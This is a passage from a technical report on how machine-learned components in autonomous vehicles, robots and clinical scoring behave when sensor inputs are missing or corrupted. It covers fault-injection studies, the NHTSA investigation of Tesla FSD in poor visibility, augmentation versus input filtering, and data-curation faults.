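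In slides titled *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, for the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024) later combined the wider set of level-of-rigor tasks with AMLAS, a method for building a documented safety argument for a learned component. They want to help a commander decide whether to use a model in a particular operation. The commander would ask whether the environment lies within the distribution of the training data, and whether weak rigor during development undermines any part of the safety argument. Nagy is a co-author, so the slides continue the earlier work more than they independently adopt it. Separately, Thengvall and Petty describe a project under a US Army contract to develop measures for certifying training datasets and models for armaments.

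## What does a learned component do when its inputs are corrupted?

When a reading arrives damaged or fails to arrive, a learned component usually still returns an answer, in the same format and at the same speed as it would for an intact reading. A conventional program is more likely to stop. If it expects a rainfall figure and receives the word "unavailable", it will often raise an error, because a programmer declared the field to be a number and the programming language enforces that. A learned component receives data that other software has already turned into numbers, and it multiplies and adds whatever numbers it gets. For example, a covered camera produces a grid of values near zero, which a network can process as readily as a street scene.

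The difference from conventional code is one of degree, since conventional code also accepts a believable wrong number if nobody has written a check for it. But a programmer who writes a rule has to name each field in it, and can then ask what should happen when that field is empty. Training has no such step. Nagy's reason for choosing a learned function is that it can reach a decision on noisy inputs. The same ability lets the component keep making decisions when the input no longer contains anything useful.

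A learned component may keep running even when its input contains an explicit error value. Computers represent the result of dividing zero by zero as a special value, "not a number". If that value enters a network, it usually spreads through the arithmetic to the final score. Any test of whether the score exceeds a threshold is then false, so code that brakes when the pedestrian score exceeds 0.5 will not brake.

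### A failed attribute in Naïve Bayes

An example with invented figures shows how much a classifier's output can depend on the way software represents a failure. Suppose a Naïve Bayes classifier must decide whether a delivery robot is walking (class A) or standing on a truck while people load it (class B), and both classes are equally common in the training data. The first attribute is a camera's report of pavement ahead, which appears in 80 percent of the walking samples and 20 percent of the loading samples. The second is a leg-motion sensor's reading, which is zero in 5 percent of the walking samples, when the robot is waiting at a kerb, and in 60 percent of the loading samples.

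Suppose a robot is walking, its camera reports pavement, and the cable to its leg sensor breaks. The software can leave the leg sensor's reading out of the product, or it can pass on a zero as if the sensor had measured it.

| Treatment of the failed sensor | Score for walking | Score for loading | Probability of walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 80% |
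| Read as a true zero | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 25% |
| Two such fields read as true zeros | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.001 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.036 | 3% |

Each probability is a score divided by the sum of the two scores. Leaving the attribute out loses some information but still gives the right answer. The false zero reverses the answer. In the last row, the same broken cable carries two fields with the same likelihoods, so the classifier counts one fault as two independent pieces of evidence. It assigns a 97 percent probability to the robot standing on a truck, when the robot is actually walking.

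The Navy team's sandbox software, which ignored true zeros, would make the opposite mistake here. If a working leg sensor read zero, the software would give walking 80 percent instead of the correct 25 percent. Neither way of handling zeros is safe unless the interface also transmits whether the source was working.

Neural networks can become overconfident for a different reason. A typical classifier ends with a softmax, a formula that raises *e* to the power of each class's score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 100 percent. The classifier has no "none of these" option unless the developers add one. Scores of 2 and 0 give the first class 88 percent. In a simple linear classifier without constant terms, doubling every input doubles the scores to 4 and 0, and the first class gets 98 percent. A unit error that inflates the inputs can therefore raise the stated confidence,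 so developers cannot rely on low confidence scores to reveal bad data.

Missing and wrong fields cause the same problem in clinical prediction. For example, a hypothetical warning score for hospital patients uses lactate, whose level in the blood rises when tissues get too little oxygen. The component computes −4 + 0.8 × lactate, in millimoles per litre, and converts the result into a probability with the logistic function. A very sick patient with a lactate of 6 gets a risk of 69 percent. If the laboratory link fails and the software enters zero, the risk falls to 2 percent. If the software enters a typical value of 1.5 instead, the risk is 6 percent, which looks more sensible but would probably still raise no alarm. If a healthy patient's lactate of 1 arrives as 9 because it was sent in milligrams per decilitre, the component reads it as millimoles per litre and gives a risk of 96 percent.

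A separate marker for an empty field can mislead the component in the same way as the randomly emptied rainfall fields. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when a patient worries them, so a component trained on past records can learn that an empty lactate field means low risk. When the link fails, it will treat the empty field as a sign of low risk even for the sickest patients.

### Damaged camera, lidar and radar data

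In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog, each at five strengths. Image classifiers lost much of their accuracy on these photographs. Newer test sets apply the same idea to cars, which often combine cameras with radar or lidar, an approach called sensor fusion. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points.

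Sensor fusion improves detection when all the sensors work, but many designs rely on having all of them. According to *SB-BEVFusion* (2026), the usual approach, which converts camera and lidar data into one shared view from above, deteriorates substantially when either source is missing, corrupted or noisy. The paper's proposed module for handling the loss of one source did better across a wide range of such conditions on MultiCorrupt, a dataset of driving scenes with corrupted sensor data. Road-mapping software has a similar problem, and *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) tests 13 combinations of camera and lidar corruption, some of which affect both sensors at once.

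Corrupted inputs are difficult to handle partly because the damage can be local. According to *SARFusion* (2026), weather and lighting often affect a whole scene, while distance, an obstruction or a local sensor failure may affect a single object. Switching from camera to lidar for the entire frame would discard good camera data about every other object. *SARFusion* instead proposes choosing between camera, lidar and fused data separately for each object.

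Wu (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five algorithms on object detection and depth estimation, using deliberate attacks rather than accidental faults. The radar attacks did comparatively little damage, especially to object detection, yet Wu concluded that fusion does not in itself guarantee robustness. These results are consistent if the algorithms rely little on radar. Corrupting the radar would then have little effect on accuracy, but the radar would also be a poor backup if the camera failed. When corrupting one sensor causes only a small loss of accuracy, a developer should therefore check how well the algorithm performs without the other sensor before treating the result as evidence of robustness.

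### From a wrong detection to a dangerous vehicle

All these experiments measure the component's accuracy, but a drop in accuracy can be harmless or fatal depending on how the errors are distributed over time. Suppose a detector processes 20 frames a second during a 20-minute drive and misses the vehicle ahead in 1,200 of the 24,000 frames, which gives it an accuracy of 95 percent. If the missed frames are isolated, each gap lasts a twentieth of a second and the car hardly moves before the next detection. If they come in one block because sunlight has flooded the camera, the car drives for a minute without detecting the vehicle ahead, which at 50 km/h is more than 800 metres.

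The software toolkit released with *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) injects faults in bursts of consecutive frames and offers four severity levels for faults that can vary in strength. *FaultGene* (2026) describes tests, run on real driving computers, that delay sensor data, shift the recorded position of a sensor, or flip individual bits in a processor. The tests treat a frame as lost if its delay exceeds what the perception software can tolerate.

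The kind of error matters as well as its timing. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a car that allows hands-off driving only on suitable roads, such as divided highways with clear lane markings. If perception rejects a suitable road, the driver keeps steering and loses only a convenience. Accepting an unsuitable road is more dangerous, because the car then allows hands-off driving where somebody needs to steer. An accuracy figure counts both mistakes equally. The usual automotive fault analysis required no special safety measures, since the driver remains responsible, but a second analysis, of performance limits, identified a hazard that could cause severe injuries. The work was done by engineers at the chip company Qualcomm and did not include an experiment.

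Researchers measure the danger directly by injecting faults into a complete driving system and recording what the vehicle does. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu that fuses camera and lidar data. They modelled 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults and tested each in 100 simulated scenarios on highways, city streets and intersections.

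They ran each scenario with and without the fault. A violation counted only if the faulty car collided, obstructed another road user, broke the speed limit, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination, while the car without the fault did none of these. This removes crashes that would have happened anyway. A search algorithm also adjusted the settings of each fault to make violations more likely, so the results indicate where Apollo is weak and not how often such faults cause trouble on the road. The averages over ten repetitions differ enormously between the two sensors:

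| Fault | Violations with the camera affected | Violations with the lidar affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95 |
| Sensor shifted | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Tian and colleagues explain the first two rows by how Apollo uses its sensors. It takes obstacle positions directly from the lidar, so a tilted lidar misplaces every obstacle, and a flat camera image contains too little depth information to correct the mistake. When the camera is tilted, the lidar data can correct the resulting error. They also describe Apollo as fairly tolerant of an ageing lidar, which seems generous because the two ageing faults averaged 61 and 51 violations, more than any camera fault.

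Among the camera faults, mist on the lens caused an average of 0.2 violations, dust 1.8, and a broken lens 34.2. Mist softens an image but leaves the outlines of objects visible, whereas cracks and heavy blur destroy them. A shift in colour balance caused an average of 9.4 violations, all involving traffic lights. Apollo misclassified green lights as red when the image had a reddish cast and stopped in traffic, and it misclassified yellow lights as green when the cast was yellowish and drove through. A check for blank or blurred images would not detect either colour cast.

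The team then tried the faults on a real car running an educational version of Apollo and reproduced more than 60 percent of the violations. This supports the simulation results, though a sizeable minority did not recur.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) altered the information that perception passes to the controller, leaving the sensors unchanged. A simulated car crossed an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The researchers ran 8,695 crossings without faults and 9,661 with them. Because they chose each perception error, they could relate its size to what the vehicle did. This comes closer to measuring both the error and its effect than recording only accuracy or only crashes.

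Overall, the faults multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09, from roughly one in a hundred crossings to three or four in a hundred. The average closest distance to another vehicle fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres.

| Error passed to the controller | Odds of collision, compared with no fault | Reduction in closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Real vehicle missed | 5.20 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 times | 1.85 m |
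| Directions rotated | 2.52 times | 1.72 m |
| Vehicle reported that is not there | 2.23 times | 1.60 m |
| Information delayed | 1.81 times | 1.11 m |
| Positions shifted | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

### Why many faults have no visible effect

The effects varied widely around the averages. Rotating the reported directions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while none of the leftward rotations made a significant difference. Errors about the first vehicle on the cross street multiplied the odds by 6.09, while errors about the third vehicle cut them to about a quarter of the baseline. Nascimento and colleagues attribute these patterns to the layout of this intersection and the direction of its traffic, and the patterns would probably differ on another road. Engineers call a fault masked when it causes an error inside the system but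 leaves the final behaviour acceptable.

Masking can happen because the error concerns something that does not affect the next decision, such as a vehicle that will arrive after the car has gone. The error may also be too small to change the decision. A controller that brakes for anything within 30 metres will still brake for a lorry at 15 metres if perception puts it at 20. If the lorry is at 28 metres, the same 5-metre error puts it at 33, and the controller will not brake.

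Frequent updates mask other faults, because a controller that receives a new estimate many times a second can recover from an occasional bad one if the next is good. In the simulated crossings, a delay of 20 simulation cycles had no significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 40 cycles tripled the odds. Faults with a probability of 1 or 5 percent also had no significant effect, while a probability of 50 percent multiplied the odds by 8.53.

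Redundancy is the remaining protection, and it explains why Apollo tolerated a tilted camera. It works only while the second source is working and can supply the missing information. Tian and colleagues found that strong light reaching the camera and lidar together significantly increased the number of violations, because both sensors lost the same part of the scene. The faults that get past these protections therefore tend to last longer than the controller can wait, concern something close to the vehicle's path, and affect the source that the rest of the system relies on most. Severe camera faults also led to violations in Apollo when objects near the car changed their motion, which is when an old or blurred estimate is least useful.

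A masked fault may still reduce the safety margin. The closest distance fell at every fault probability that Nascimento and colleagues tried, including those that did not affect collisions. A test that counts only crashes would miss that loss. The figures need some caution, however, because the reduction was 1.62 metres at a probability of 1 percent and 1.77 metres at 50 percent, an oddly small difference for a fiftyfold increase in faults. Perhaps even rare faults affected most crossings, or switching on the injection software changed the simulation in some other way.

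Masking also makes faults hard to find by driving. A fleet with a misaligned camera can drive a long distance without incident before it meets a traffic situation where the misalignment matters. A record without incidents is therefore weak evidence that the component handles the fault well.

### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while a person supervises. FSD perceives the road only through cameras, so no second kind of sensor can mask a camera fault. When Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver.

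The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. In one of them, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had identified nine crashes by 18 March 2026, when it closed that phase and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis.

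NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists glare and airborne obscurants as examples of what degraded the camera images. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The function that finds vehicles therefore failed together with the one that should report poor visibility. If both depend on the same cameras, as seems likely in a car with no other sensor watching the road, a single corrupted input could explain both failures.

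Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis was that the update, if installed, might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also stated publicly that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. In March, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or in which cars, and it is also concerned about the updated system. NHTSA believes that the crash count may be too low, because Tesla said that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently.

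The account of what the software did in the reviewed crashes is an investigator's finding at an early stage, while the claim that FSD has a defect is an allegation. The regulator wrote in March that the data "raise concerns", and NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, lists the failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver under the heading "Alleged Defect". NHTSA has not concluded that the defect exists or that it caused the nine crashes. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from nine crashes without knowing how far the cars drove in fog or glare. The letter requests monthly mileage by driving mode, which would supply only part of that figure.

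In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and requests any tests of the effect on drivers. For two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test sets contain, along with counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. These figures could help distinguish a detector trained on few such scenes from one whose threshold Tesla had set too high.

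Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those answers to 23 September. The engineering analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and investigators are examining six more incidents. Such an analysis is required before NHTSA can pursue a recall, according to Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. By early December 2026, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

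## Should a component be trained on corrupted data, or should such data be stopped first?

In some of the Tesla crashes, the software lost track of a vehicle in poor images and also failed to report that the images were poor. Developers can address the first failure by training a component on blurred, noisy or incomplete samples so that it copes with them, and the second by putting a check in front of the component that detects and withholds bad data. Nagy asks developers whether the software will filter its input or calculate from less significant attributes. The answers depend on each other, because a component must work without any reading that the filter withholds.

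### Training on damaged images

Augmentation means altering training examples while keeping their labels. A photograph of a lorry keeps the label "lorry" after a program has blurred or darkened it. The loss then penalises the network for classifying the altered picture as anything else, so the network learns to rely less on details that blurring destroys.

Training on altered data is valid only if the alteration leaves the right answer unchanged. Colour shifts are harmless in pictures of lorries, but a network that learns to ignore colour will be poor at reading traffic lights.

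Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report some of the best recent results on small images in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They mixed real photographs with computer-generated ones, redrew many of them in the style of randomly chosen paintings, and applied ordinary changes of colour and geometry. Redrawing makes surface texture an unreliable clue, so the network probably relies more on shape. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two standard image collections, with and without this training.

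| Test images | CIFAR-100, ordinary training | CIFAR-100, augmented | TinyImageNet, ordinary training | TinyImageNet, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.4 | 82.4 | 62.0 | 73.1 |
| Standard corruptions | 48.1 | 71.1 | 24.7 | 49.3 |
| Corruptions unlike the standard ones | 46.7 | 61.6 | 31.0 | 44.7 |

Clean accuracy also rose, though on TinyImageNet the generated images alone account for all of that rise. When the team also erased patches of the CIFAR-100 training images and added noise, accuracy on the standard corruptions rose by 1.7 points but clean accuracy fell by 1.2. Each pass through the training data took about 2.6 times as long as in ordinary training. The network still misclassified about half of the corrupted TinyImageNet images, so a safety engineer could not treat the problem as solved.

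### Does the tolerance carry over to new corruptions?

The main argument for training a component on corrupted data is that nobody can list every fault in advance, but training on many kinds of corruption prepares the component for other kinds. Nagy recommends tens of thousands of random variations for this reason, but concedes that a model is not trained for anything truly unexpected.

Training a network on some kinds of corruption may not prepare it for others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort pictures into 16 categories under many kinds of distortion, leaving out one kind of noise. The omitted noise was either "salt and pepper", which turns random pixels black or white, or uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount. The networks did well on the distortions they were trained on.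 On the omitted noise they scored 11 to 14 percent, compared with about 6 percent for guessing and above 70 percent for a network trained on that noise. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but training on one did not help with the other.

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) measured how close each augmentation came to each corruption in a network's internal representation of images. Error on a corruption tended to be lower when the nearest augmented sample was closer to it. They then built a new set of corruptions that were unlike those in the standard ImageNet-C set but about equally hard for an ordinarily trained network. Adding noise to training images in square patches cut the error by 8.8 percentage points on the standard set but only 1.1 points on the new one. For the strongest combination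 of methods they tried, the gain shrank from 17.1 points to 9.4.

Siedel and colleagues' results follow the same pattern but are more encouraging. On CIFAR-100, the gain was 23 points for standard corruptions and 15 for dissimilar ones, so about two thirds of the gain carried over.

There is also evidence that very large and varied training sets give a more general tolerance. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tests models on six new distortions that rarely occur in web pictures, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller ones. The best models matched or beat the best human observers, but tolerance was still uneven. One large network recognised 45.2 percent of the mosaics and 24.6 percent of pictures covered in stickers. Training on the same distortions raised these figures to 80.6 and 67.4 percent and lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 99.8 to 99.2 percent. Li and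 colleagues ran this training only to check that the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be recognised, and they do not recommend it for general robustness.

They also give a reason to distrust older ImageNet-C scores. Web pictures often contain blur, noise and compression damage, so a model trained on them has already seen most of the benchmark's corruptions. A high score may reflect familiarity with those corruptions.

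Carry-over is therefore partial, and it depends more on the range of the variations than on their number. Training on ten thousand kinds of speckle may not help a component handle images from a cracked lens. Mintun and colleagues found that a very small share of similar samples is enough. The error on one kind of noise stayed low until that noise had almost vanished from the training mixture. This weakens the case for specifying an exact ratio of faulty to normal samples, at least for image noise. The ratio still matters for the rainfall reading, because an empty field there is evidence about the weather.

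*Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026), a study of simulated robots that learn by trial and error, warns that noise in training can also do harm and notes that developers must know the kind of corruption beforehand. It proposes a method that needs no noisy training.

### Removing whole sensors during training

A more drastic form of augmentation, called modality dropout, removes an entire sensor from some training samples, so the component must produce its output from the remaining data. In *UniBEV* (2023), a detector of objects around a car, half of the training steps use camera and lidar together, a quarter use lidar alone and a quarter use the camera alone. Training on secondary attributes applies the same idea to individual fields by leaving the primary field blank in some samples and keeping the backup.

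*Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on a set of driving scenes. It scored them by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects with fewer false detections.

| Detector | Sensors removed in training? | Both sensors | No lidar | No camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
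| CMT | Yes | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MetaBEV | Yes | 68.0 | 39.0 | 63.6 |
| UniBEV | Yes | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| UniTR | No | 70.5 | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| DeepInteraction | No | 69.9 | 0.0 | 53.9 |
| BEVFusion | No | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |

The designs differ in more than their training, so the table does not isolate the effect of dropout. Still, the difference in the "No lidar" column is hard to attribute to anything else, and dropout brings no consistent loss when both sensors work. *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), which introduced CMT, also reports that the removals did not affect CMT's performance with both sensors.

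A component that keeps working after losing a sensor may still be unfit for driving. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its model keeps 85 percent of its precision without cameras and 67 percent without lidar, and describes this as preserving essential safety margins. The experiment measured detection without a moving vehicle, so it cannot support that description.

Removing inputs at random harmed a real robot's performance. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, trained a two-armed robot on six tasks, including folding a towel and closing a zip. Its inputs were camera images, motor currents and a written instruction. The team used the network's internal weighting of its inputs to estimate which one it relied on most, and removed that input during part of the training. They also rewarded the network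 for relying on its inputs evenly. In the test, the robot lost all camera images in a random tenth of the steps at which it planned its next movements.

| Training | Successes with all inputs | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Most-used input removed | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Random input removed | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

The totals in the second row are equal, but the results differ by task. With every input working, the ordinary robot closed the zip in three of five attempts, while the robot with targeted training failed all five. Five attempts are too few to conclude much about any one task. The random version also lacked the reward for relying evenly on its inputs, so random choice alone may not explain its poor result. The robot lost inputs in the test in the same way as in training, so the test does not show how it would handle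 a smeared lens.

### Checking data before the component uses them

Stopping corrupted data starts with a data schema, a machine-readable statement of what each field may contain. For the rainfall reading, the schema could require a number between 0 and 300, in millimetres per hour, that is no more than 20 minutes old. Software checks every message against the schema and rejects any that do not fit. Requiring a specific unit would also have stopped the blood test result that arrived in milligrams per decilitre.

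Range checks of this kind cannot stop wrong values that are believable, but consistency checks can stop some of them by comparing fields. A ship that reports 30 knots should cover about 930 metres in a minute. If its reported positions over that minute are only 100 metres apart, at least one of the fields is wrong, although each looks normal alone. The check does not show which field to reject, and it fails if a single fault has shifted both so that they still agree.

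These rules need little compute and are easy to review. However, they take work to write and keep up to date, and they can reject extreme values that are correct. For example, a rainfall limit based on ordinary years may discard a correct reading during the worst storm in a century.

Images need a different approach, because no range of values defines what a street looks like. One kind of unfamiliar-input detector uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. The network rebuilds inputs badly when they differ from its training data, so a large rebuilding error is a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

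US Navy engineers tried this in a prototype eventually intended to track activity on carrier decks. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023) trained an autoencoder on small images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, and its error grew as they rotated the digits further. A classifier trained on the same range identified every digit correctly at rotations between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22 percent between 90 and 120 degrees.

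Both of those ranges lie outside the training data, but only the second is dangerous. A detector that withheld all unfamiliar inputs would therefore discard some that the classifier handles perfectly. Goodman and colleagues report that rebuilding error and unfamiliarity rise together. They do not report how many bad inputs a given threshold would miss or how many good ones it would reject, and whether a detector makes a system safer depends on both rates.

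### When most alarms are false

For example, suppose a car's camera gives an unusable image in 100 of every million seconds (about 278 hours) of driving. A detector on a sensitive setting catches 95 percent of the bad seconds and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the good ones. On a stricter setting, it catches 80 percent of the bad seconds and raises a false alarm in 0.05 percent of the good ones.

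After every alarm, the car brakes and hands control to the driver. Assume that this fallback removes the danger of the fault but itself causes a collision once in 10,000 alarms, because a following car is too close or the driver is not ready. Assume also that one in 100 bad seconds without an alarm causes a collision.

| Per million seconds | No detector | Sensitive detector | Stricter detector |
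|---|---|---|---|
| Bad seconds missed | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 0 | 9,999 | 500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | – | 0.9% | 14% |
| Collisions from missed faults | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Collisions from fallbacks | 0 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| All collisions | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.26 |

The sensitive detector catches nearly every fault but leaves the car slightly less safe than having no detector. Faults are so rare that its false alarms, which occur in 1 percent of fault-free seconds, far outnumber the seconds with faults. The stricter detector misses four times as many faults but cuts collisions by about three quarters.

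A true alarm prevents a collision risk of 1 in 100, and every alarm, true or false, adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, so at least one alarm in 100 must be true for the detector to break even. The sensitive setting falls just short of that. It would also interrupt the driver about 36 times an hour, and people soon stop responding to frequent, mostly false alarms.

Requiring an alarm to persist for three seconds would remove many brief false alarms, but a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel about 42 metres on bad images in that time. Software can recognise an empty field or a dead link with almost no false alarms, however rare the fault is, so the calculation does not apply to those faults.

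The risk of the fallback depends on the machine. A car can usually pull over, but an aircraft cannot stop in the air. The Navy's delivery robot can stand still safely enough, but stopping makes it late, which is one cause of delivery to the wrong person.

### Withholding one source and carrying on

If only one source is bad, the software can fall back by withholding that source and letting the component continue with the others. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports that combining a corrupted sensor with a good one can give worse results than using the good one alone. Its method estimates how reliable the camera data are and gives unreliable data less weight. Under sensor failure, this method lost 1.2 points, against about 5 for a strong competitor. In *Diverse via bounded Agreement* (2026), partly corrupted signals from radio identification tags sometimes did more harm than missing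 ones. Both findings of harm support withholding a doubtful source, provided that the component can distinguish a withheld value from a true zero. *t-READi* (2024) found that filling in zeros for a missing sensor only biased the network.

A component can handle corrupted data only if enough information remains. *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?* (2026) tested several vision networks with some of their sensors missing. Every network's performance collapsed with only a depth sensor or only an event camera (which registers changes in brightness), but the pretrained networks recovered sharply with any two sensors.

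Another option is to predict the missing sensor data from earlier frames. *ModalPatch* (2026) did this and raised the precision of existing detectors by an average of 11 percent when 30 percent of the data were missing. Prediction suits short gaps because earlier frames don't show anything that has appeared since, such as a pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van.

Withholding corrupted data has an advantage that the experiments do not measure directly. An image can be corrupted in an unlimited number of ways, and tolerance to one kind of corruption only partly carries over to others. If a filter removes the corrupted source, the component only has to handle a missing source. With a camera, lidar and radar, there are six ways to lose one or two of the three, and developers can train and test on all six.

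Park and colleagues' own detector comes close to this design. It has one decoder for camera data, one for lidar and one for both, and a learned router chooses among them for each possible object. The only failure it was trained on was the total loss of a sensor, yet it beat CMT by 6.7 points when the lidar covered only the 120 degrees ahead. Its weak point is the router, which is also a learned component and can choose the wrong decoder when a sensor fails in an unfamiliar way.

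### Does tolerance help an attacker?

Training a component to tolerate variation may also lead it to accept inputs it should reject. Nagy gives the example of a telephone that learns to accept its owner in a headband and may then accept a stranger too. Nagy sees the same risk in training on secondary and tertiary attributes, and asks developers to formally analyze the balance between versatility and security. The paper does not test the effect.

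The evidence depends on the kind of attack. In the best-known kind, an attacker makes tiny changes to an input that cause the component to give a different answer. Varied training data do not seem to make such attacks easier in general. Siedel and colleagues note that all the top models on RobustBench, a public ranking, use generated images in training to resist them. But Mintun and colleagues treat resistance to attack and resistance to accidental corruption as separate properties, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

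In the headband case, the component instead ignores a change that should have altered its answer. Research gives this worry some support. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2019) described the problem. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues showed that defences against tiny changes can make a classifier worse at noticing small changes that do alter the right answer. Those experiments used deliberate defences, not headbands or backup sensors, so they support Nagy's mechanism but don't show how large the effect would be in a weapon or a telephone.

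Backup attributes may also give an attacker a choice of targets. An attacker who jams the weather link forces the planner to rely on the truck's camera, which a bucket of water might fool. Filters can be exploited too, since anyone who can set off the alarm can stop the robot. A developer could measure the risk from backup attributes by counting how many impostors the component accepts before and after the extra training. If the number rises, the telephone could ask for a passcode whenever something covers the owner's forehead.

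### Which faults suit which answer

Smith and colleagues combine both approaches in layers, using prevention during training for expected errors and protection around the component for unexpected ones. During training, they would build the safety thresholds into the loss function, and they caution that very diverse data can keep training from converging.

Besides using monitoring and diverse redundancy for protection, the system disengages the hazardous output or the whole component if confidence falls too low.

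Smith and colleagues' safety argument for masking a hazardous output rests on the stated assumption that the system can detect when the output crosses its limit. The false-alarm example shows how much the argument depends on that assumption. The benefit of redundancy similarly depends on whether failures are independent. If two implementations each fail independently once in 1,000 inputs, they fail together once in a million. If a tenth of their failures come from a gap in shared training data, they fail together about once in 10,000.

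The evidence supports dividing the faults roughly as follows.

| Fault | Better answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Empty field, dead link, out-of-date message | Stop it, mark it as missing, and train for its absence | Detection is nearly certain |
| Impossible or contradictory value | Stop it, then treat it as missing | A written rule is cheap and easy to review |
| Rain, mild blur, ordinary sensor noise | Train on it | It is common and foreseeable, and constant fallback would be dangerous |
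| Loss of a whole sensor | Train with sensors removed, then slow down or stop | The component can bridge the gap but performs worse |
| Rare damage that nobody foresaw | Strict detector, diverse backup and fallback | Tolerance carries over only in part |
| Believable wrong value, accidental or forged | Compare it with an independent source | The value passes range checks, and training cannot supply the true one |

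Whether a case belongs in the third row or the fifth depends on how severe the corruption is. Light rain on a lens belongs in the training data, but at some point the image no longer shows the pedestrian, and training cannot recover what the camera did not record. Developers can look for that point by gradually increasing the corruption in tests, and set the detector to withhold images shortly before the component's errors become dangerous.

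## How does poor curation of training data cause dangerous behaviour?

A filter that withholds bad images from a component cannot correct what the component has already learned from bad examples. Faults in training data can arise at any step of curation, as people request, collect, select and label data, join them with data from other sources, split them into training and test sets, track versions, and update the data as conditions change. The table gives a typical fault for each step, using the invented example of a driverless tractor that pulls baggage carts around an airport and must stop for people.

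| Step | Typical fault | Path to a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The request asks only for daytime video. | The tractor also works at night and misses people under floodlights. |
| Collection | Mechanics kneeling beside aircraft wheels hardly ever appear. | The tractor does not brake for a kneeling mechanic. |
| Selection | Engineers keep the clearest pictures, in which everyone wears a yellow vest. | The detector learns the vest and misses a pilot in a dark uniform. |
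| Labelling | One firm marks half-hidden people and another leaves them out. | The detector gives low scores to people behind carts. |
| Joining | Pictures with people come from one airport and empty scenes from another. | The detector learns to tell the airports apart. |
| Splitting | Neighbouring video frames go into both training and test sets. | The test overstates accuracy, and the tractor enters service too early. |
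| Versioning | Engineers correct the labels, then retrain on the old copy. | A fault they thought they had fixed returns. |
| Updating | The airport switches to orange vests, but nobody adds new pictures. | The detector misses people it used to find. |

None of these faults stops the training program or produces an error message. A bad split is particularly harmful because it can hide the other faults from testers.

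### Requests that leave out rare cases

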